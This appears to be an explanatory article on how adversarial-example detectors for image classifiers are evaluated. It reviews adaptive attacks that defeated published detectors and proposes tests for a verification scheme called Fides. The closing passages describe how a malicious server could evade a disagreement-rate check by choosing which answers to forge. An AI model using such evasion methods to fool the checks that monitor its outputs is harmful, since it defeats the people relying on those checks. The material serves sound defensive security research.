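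Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Many developers had tested their detectors only against weak attacks such as FGSM. One detector, which uses the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of untouched pictures.

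The fully informed attacker got past all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner measured protection by how much more the attacker had to change the picture:

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for attacked pictures | MNIST | 98.5% caught | Always succeeds, with changes 10% larger |
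| Network reading internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false positives | Succeeds with changes 34% larger |
| Random changes to the classifier (dropout) | MNIST | 75% caught | Succeeds 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger |
| Blurring the picture | MNIST | 80% of low-confidence attacks undone | Succeeds with no larger changes |

The dropout detector was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes five times as large, though people still could not notice them. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They worked out why, revised the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, the detector would have looked fairly robust, so a failed attack may show only that the attack was weak.

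Keeping the weights secret gave little protection. In one test, the attacker trained a copy of the defence on half of the data while the defender used the other half. Examples made against the copy fooled the defender's version 98% of the time, the same rate as without any defence.

A standard batch test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) could not distinguish 100 attacked digits, or even 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, from clean ones, although the attacker had not tried to evade it. DDAD's tuned kernel does much better, but the adaptive attack it was tested against may have been too weak.

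### Defences that had passed their developers' tests

MagNet, which compares images with their autoencoder reconstructions, shows how much a detector's results can depend on who tests it. Meng and Chen reported that it handled more than 99% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST at every confidence level they tried, but they claimed protection only against attackers who don't know the autoencoders' weights.

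Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested that claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained their own autoencoders and made adversarial examples to fool them. These examples got past the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, with changes 37% and 50% larger than those needed without a defence. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) then reported that MagNet can fail even against an attacker who does not know about it but uses a different kind of attack.

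Carlini and Wagner also defeated APE-GAN, a network that cleans pictures before classification. The attacked pictures were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and cleaning increased that distance to 5.8. A test should therefore attack the recovery method as well as the detector.

Developers later began to run their own adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried to run such tests, and got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. Surviving a standard package of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

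The asymmetrical training behind GAT, which gives each class its own detector, was one of the thirteen. Outside researchers found a way past it, although its developers had tested it with some care. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) attacked the classifier alone, the detectors alone and both together. When an existing combined attack kept getting stuck, they designed a more effective one. They reported that fooling their best models took an average change of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the dropout detector.

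*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly show most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. It attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing security. A developer who tries and fails to break a defence has shown only that their own attacks didn't work.

### What a sound test requires

A test should begin by stating what the attacker knows and can change, and what counts as success. Developers who rely on a secret, such as the detector's weights, should still let the attacker train a copy of the defence, since that was enough to defeat MagNet.

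The attack has to target the classifier and the detector together. An attack on the classifier alone simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, and an attack on the detector alone may produce pictures that the classifier still gets right. For the same reason, Yin and colleagues count a missed detection only if the picture also fools the classifier. Suppose 60 of 100 perturbed pictures fool the classifier, and the detector flags 50 of those and 10 of the other 40. The detection rate that matters to the client is 50 out of 60, or 83%, while counting all the perturbed pictures would give 60%.

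The tester should set the false-positive rate on untouched pictures before running any attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, because accuracy alone can hide many false alarms.

Testing on more than one dataset is necessary because a detector may rely on a quirk of the data. One of the ten detectors worked on MNIST because the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always black, and the attacks had changed them. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the same detector found no difference between attacked and untouched images.

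Finally, other people should be able to repeat the test. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the developers had not released their code. Readers can use Tramèr's comparison with robust classifiers to identify implausible claims without any code, but not to learn how to defeat a particular detector.

### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Mizrahi and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on U-CAN and five other detectors in 2025. The table shows average F1 scores. As before, scores below 66.7% are raised to that figure, which is what a detector would score by flagging everything. DKNN compares a picture's internal features with those of similar clean pictures.

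| Detector | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| U-CAN with DNR | 90.1% | 70.0% |
| AEAE | 88.9% | 66.9% |
| DCTFF | 86.6% | 67.1% |
| DKNN | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| DNR | 78.3% | 67.5% |
| ShuffleDetect | 76.9% | 74.9% |

AEAE and DCTFF became almost useless because the attacker designed the perturbation to keep the model's outputs for the picture and its altered copy similar.

ShuffleDetect seems to have held up best, but the adaptive attack used to test it probably didn't work. In 15 of the 18 settings, the detector's score was within one percentage point of its score against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, and in six the scores were identical. The attacker gained almost nothing by knowing about the detector, more likely because the attack was poorly fitted than because the defence was strong.

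U-CAN may also have had an easy test, because Mizrahi and colleagues attacked it with a method that other researchers had designed for DKNN. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose each threshold after the attack, so all six detectors' scores are probably too high.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 verifier detected 38.8% of adaptive PGD attacks. This rate is lower but more informative, because they set the thresholds in advance. A client can use that figure for planning unless someone finds a better attack.

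### The missing test in Fides

Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detection algorithm, which is realistic in their design. Every client receives the trained detector, and clients' devices can act as servers, so the owner of a malicious server may already have the detector. As a client, the owner can also request the verification model's vectors.

The advanced prediction switching attack in the Fides experiments uses only some of this knowledge. It either averages the top two probabilities or uses a home-made verification model, and neither method searches for the vector that the trained detector is most likely to accept. The published accuracies are also not broken down by method.

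A direct search would add little against a detector that receives only the cross-entropy and flags every value above a cut-off. With the verification vector $(0.85, 0.10, 0.05)$ from the cat photograph, any forgery that changes the class to dog or truck has a cross-entropy of at least 0.857. The careful forgery scores 0.863, so it is close to the best possible attack on such a detector. But Kumar and colleagues trained a network because one cut-off wasn't enough. Their detector may accept some middle range of values, and an attack designed without querying the detector would find that range only by luck.

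The generator used in training comes closest to an adaptive attacker, but Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the finished generator gets past the finished detector. Even that figure would not be enough, because the detector was trained against that same generator. A better test would freeze the detector and then either train a new generator against it or search for the best forgery for each picture.

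Such a test would have to measure what share of class-changing forgeries passes the detector at false-positive rates of, say, 1% and 5%. The tester would set both rates using pictures that none of the networks had trained on, including some on which the two models naturally disagree. The tester should report results separately for pictures on which the models originally agreed and those on which they disagreed, and for attackers who know the verification model's vector and those who have to estimate it.

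The results would be easier to interpret alongside two baselines. The first flags every answer whose top class differs from the verification model's, and the second returns the verification model's class after each alarm. Kumar and colleagues have released their code, so outside researchers could run the whole test.

### Forgeries that look like natural disagreements

Even a perfect detector can't catch every forgery. If forged answers look exactly like natural disagreements, the total variation between the two is zero, and the detector has to treat them alike. Let $d$ be the share of untouched answers on which the models disagree. A detector that flags a share $g$ of all disagreements catches a share $g$ of these forgeries and flags a share $gd$ of untouched answers. If it raises no other false alarms, its true-positive rate $t$ at a false-positive rate $u$ is

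$$t = \frac{u}{d} \qquad (u \le d)$$

If $d$ is 20%, the detector catches 25% of these forgeries at a false-positive rate of 5%, and only 5% of them at a rate of 1%. To catch them all, it has to flag every natural disagreement, and therefore 20% of untouched answers.

The attacker can't always produce such a forgery, because it can't change the verification model's output. If that model gives cat a probability of 0.9999, an uncompromised service model will rarely return another class, so any forged class stands out. An attacker who can choose among many pictures will prefer those on which the verification model is uncertain, but one who needs to change the answer for a particular clear photograph may have no way to avoid detection.

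Forging many answers leaves a trace in the rate of disagreement, even if no single forgery is recognisable. Suppose the server forges a share $f$ of answers at random, and every forged answer disagrees with the verification model. The rate becomes

$$d' = d + f(1-d)$$

With $d = 20\%$ and $f = 10\%$, it rises to 28%. Over 200 queries, the client would expect 40 disagreements from an honest server and 56 from this one. The standard error of the honest rate, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

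$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 2.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The increase of 8 points is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. A client that raises an alarm at 50 or more disagreements would wrongly accuse an honest server in about 5% of batches and detect this attack in about 85%. Raising the limit to 54 reduces false alarms to about 1% and detection to about 65%.

In general, the increase in standard errors is

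$$z = f\sqrt{\frac{n(1-d)}{d}}$$

where $n$ is the number of queries. If the server forges only 1% of answers, the client needs 20,000 queries for the same strength of evidence. If the natural rate is 5% instead of 20%, 200 queries are enough to make forging 10% of answers stand out by more than six standard errors. Models that agree more often therefore make this test much more sensitive.

The test needs a reliable estimate of the natural rate, which the client can't get from a server it doesn't trust. The provider has to run both models on its own machines, using pictures like the client's. Uncertainty in the estimate reduces the evidence from 2.8 standard errors to 2.0 if the provider measures the rate on 200 pictures, and to about 2.6 if it uses 1,000.

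The natural disagreement rate must also stay stable. If a camera starts working at night and the harder pictures raise that rate to 28%, the client gets the same alarm as in an attack. The verification model's vectors can help distinguish the two cases, because the server can't alter them. If that model's confidence has dropped, the pictures have probably changed. If its answers look the same as before and only the disagreements have increased, the client has more reason to suspect the server.

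The calculation also assumes the pictures are independent. If a video shows each object in ten nearly identical frames, 200 frames provide roughly as much evidence as 20 separate pictures. The standard error is then about 9 points, larger than the increase the client is trying to detect.

An attacker who knows about the test can evade it by choosing which answers to forge instead of forging at random. If the server turns 5% of all answers from agreement into disagreement and another 5% from disagreement into agreement, the rate stays at 20%. To do this, it has to know or guess the verification model's class for each of those pictures.
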